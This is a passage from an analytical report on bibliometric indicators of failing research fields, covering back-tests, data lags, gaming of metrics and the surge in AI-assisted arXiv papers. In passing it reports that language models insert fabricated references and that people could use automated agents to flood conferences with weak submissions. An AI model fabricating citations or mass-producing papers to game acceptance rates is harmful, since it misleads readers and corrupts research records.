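A funder who treated the lowest tenth as failing would be wrong about nearly eight subfields out of ten and would miss about 12 of the 14 collapses. The calculation is rough, because subfields can move between groups over time. A collapse is a loss of citations and doesn't prove that the research was wrong, since researchers may stop citing a subfield because they have answered its main question.

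Smaller tests are less informative. *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) tested six proposed signs of failure on only two cases, cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water. Four signs fitted both cases: a few founding papers, a rush of researchers in and out, several disciplines taking part, and a rapid rise and fall in publications. A rise in the number of authors per paper did not fit, and the evidence on short, quickly published papers was mixed.

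The polywater literature grew from 20 publications in 1968 to 132 in 1970, then fell to 13 in 1973. Ackermann had no successful field for comparison, so he could not count false alarms. Work on high-temperature superconductivity also grew explosively at first, but it lasted. Two of the four signs include the decline itself, so they come too late to serve as a warning.

Lehmann and colleagues searched for failed projects among 4,367 high-risk grants from the European Research Council and the US National Institutes of Health. They selected projects with three or fewer publications, then looked for more papers in other databases, Google Scholar and the acknowledgements in the researchers' own papers. Only 30 candidates remained. Each extra search had found papers missing from the earlier records, so an analyst who stopped at the first database would have mistaken incomplete records for failure.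 They acknowledge that the three-paper limit is arbitrary, and they wanted to find people to interview, not to estimate how often projects fail.

Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are the obvious example to include of a field that declined and recovered. Vasan and West (2018), in *Measuring scientific buzz*, found that neural networks produced by far the largest burst of keywords in AI research between 1991 and 2000, but that AI had no powerful bursts between 2005 and 2012. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) dates the loss of interest to the mid-1990s, when a more efficient rival method, the support vector machine, began to rise. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (2022) attributes the recovery partly to more powerful computers. A measure of topic growth in 2005 would probably have flagged neural networks as stalled, even though much of what they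 lacked was hardware. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026), which covers centuries of mathematics, could be used to find more subjects that declined and recovered.

Even the label "failed" can be uncertain. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes how scientists came to regard the claims for cold fusion as disreputable as well as false. If the analyst labels fields by their reputation, the back-test partly measures how well an indicator predicts reputation. Failures established by a large direct test, such as research on depression genes, make better cases.

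An indicator's apparent accuracy also depends on the proportion of failed fields in the test sample. Suppose an indicator flags eight of ten failed fields and two of ten healthy ones, so that 80% of its alarms are correct. If only one field in ten fails in practice, the same indicator applied to 100 fields would give eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31% would be correct.

### The latest years

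The Emerging Technology Observatory treats the latest two years of data as possibly incomplete. The simplest way to handle this is to end every trend before those years. Any indicator with a 24-month citation window has to stop there anyway.

If a funder needs a more recent figure, the analyst can adjust an incomplete count. If older snapshots show that the database usually holds 80% of a year's papers twelve months after the year ends, a count of 400 at that point becomes an estimate of 500. The analyst should give a range based on how much that percentage has varied. The adjustment fails if the database has recently changed how it collects records, as OpenAlex did in November 2025.

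Counts for the latest months can also be too high. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), Woit counted theoretical particle physics papers on arXiv and found 1,137 for January 2026, up 73% from 659 a year earlier. A reader suggested that the search was using the date of each paper's latest revision, which exaggerates recent growth. By original submission date, the count rose 13%, from 544 to 617.

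### When a measure affects funding

Back-tests use records from people who were not trying to score well on the indicator, so an indicator that passes every back-test may still stop working once it affects grants. Researchers then have reasons to change what they publish. They can split one result into several papers to raise output, trade citations with a friendly group in another field to raise outside use, or give an old topic a new name to make the ideas look new.

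Rules that limit volume create loopholes. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. According to the Russian-language news site The Insider, a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it, so a team can divide the uploads among its members. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that October.

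Conference acceptance rates can be manipulated too. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that people could use automated agents to submit papers in bulk. If a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, adding many weak papers allows more of the others to be accepted. The average rating of ICLR submissions has dropped from 5.44 to 5.14, and scores from a detector of AI-written text rose faster for papers that were not accepted than for accepted ones. These figures show that submissions got weaker, but not that anyone deliberately manipulated the rates, and such detectors make mistakes.

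An analyst can reduce gaming by using several indicators, marking on every chart the date when funders began using an indicator, and reading a new random sample of papers each year. If output rises after that date but the share of papers with independently verified results does not, researchers may be trying to raise their scores on the indicator. Keeping the formula secret would make gaming harder, but it would also stop researchers from challenging errors in their own records.

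### Papers written with AI

AI systems weaken the link between the number of papers and the human work behind them. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* summarises a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Some of the gap may exist because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The study also found that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.6%, so AI adoption could also cause a drop in the change-of-topics indicator.

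Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each publish one paper a year. If half of them start using AI agents and publish three, output doubles to 200 papers even though nobody has joined the field.

arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that its moderators were struggling to keep up. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) looked for the cause using only submission counts and metadata, without trying to detect AI-written text. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction.

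From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers with no computer science listing was 17% above its earlier trend. The increase followed the release of models that can work for long periods on their own. The timing does not prove that the models caused the increase, but the pattern across fields is consistent with that explanation. Mathematics papers outside computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and single-author papers rose by 70% in a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. Output sped up in theoretical particle physics but not in experimental particle physics.

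Contaldi attributes two thirds of the rise in mathematics submissions to a larger number of distinct authors, so a few prolific authors do not explain most of it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) found 170% more mathematics authors with at least ten submissions, but Contaldi points out that the number of authors above any fixed threshold tends to rise with total volume. The growth in distinct authors means that AI use could inflate entry rates as well as paper counts, because a person who publishes one AI-assisted paper and never returns still counts as a newcomer.

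The evidence is less clear for alignment research. Contaldi found no break in 2026 in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence or for language research, where many alignment papers appear. But those categories had been growing by about 45% a year since 2022, which makes an extra rise hard to see, and AI assistance may have caused some of that growth. If the pattern from physics holds, theoretical alignment work will grow more than experiments that need a lot of computing power. Analysts should therefore plot theory and experiments separately, along with the share of papers that have one author.

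Even the reported size of the increase depends on the source. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's growth rates imply that they only doubled. Contaldi includes papers cross-listed from other categories, which may account for some of the difference.

AI writing also affects references. According to The Next Web, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Fabricated references probably have little direct effect on citation indicators, because a made-up paper usually has no database record to receive the citation. When a language model cites a real paper that the author hasn't read, the citation could distort the indicators more, because it looks as if the author used the paper.

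A correct result is a contribution even if an AI agent produced it, but the analyst should stop treating paper counts as a measure of effort. The analyst should also report the number of active researchers separately and give more weight to results that other teams have verified or used.

### Whether to cut funding on this evidence

One argument against cutting a programme because of a low reading is that such readings are often false alarms. Most of the subfields with the lowest diffusion in Kang and colleagues' data did not collapse, and funders who had abandoned neural networks in 2005 would have missed their recovery. In the preprint of the diffusion study, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) say that their index should not replace a full judgement of research quality. They add that small, close-knit groups, which would score badly on diffusion, may be crucial for starting risky projects.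 In alignment, a low reading may also reflect missing papers, because companies keep some of their research private.

Supporters of indicators can reply that a funder without them will rely largely on reputation, which has also failed in the past. The leader of the heart stem cell work sat on journal boards and grant panels while the field was growing. The biomedical subfields were more likely to collapse if elite scientists wrote a larger share of their papers. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six. Reputation can also shut a field out, as it did with cold fusion, and researchers then have no formula to check or dispute.

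The reply is a good reason to collect the data, but it does not show that using indicators leads to better decisions than relying on experts. Kang and colleagues drew their subfields from the work of elite scientists, so the sample provides little evidence about fields without such scientists. Some of the later grants may have paid for sound work, including attempts to find out what had gone wrong. A fair test would compare the errors in grant reviewers' forecasts with those in indicator-based forecasts for the same fields.

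Until someone runs that contest, an alarm can justify an outside review but not an automatic cut. Reviewing the ten lowest-scoring programmes out of 100 takes a few weeks of experts' time, while cutting them could end seven or eight that would have survived. Reviewers should include people who know the methods but do not depend on the field for their careers. A funder should also review some programmes with good scores, because most of the collapses in the biomedical data were outside the lowest-scoring group.

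Cutting a flagged programme's funding also makes it harder to tell whether the flag was right, because a programme that loses its money will publish less and attract fewer citations, which will seem to confirm the flag. If reviewers cannot agree on a group of flagged programmes, the funder could renew some of them at random and follow them all for several years. The number that recover with funding would be a direct count of the false alarms.
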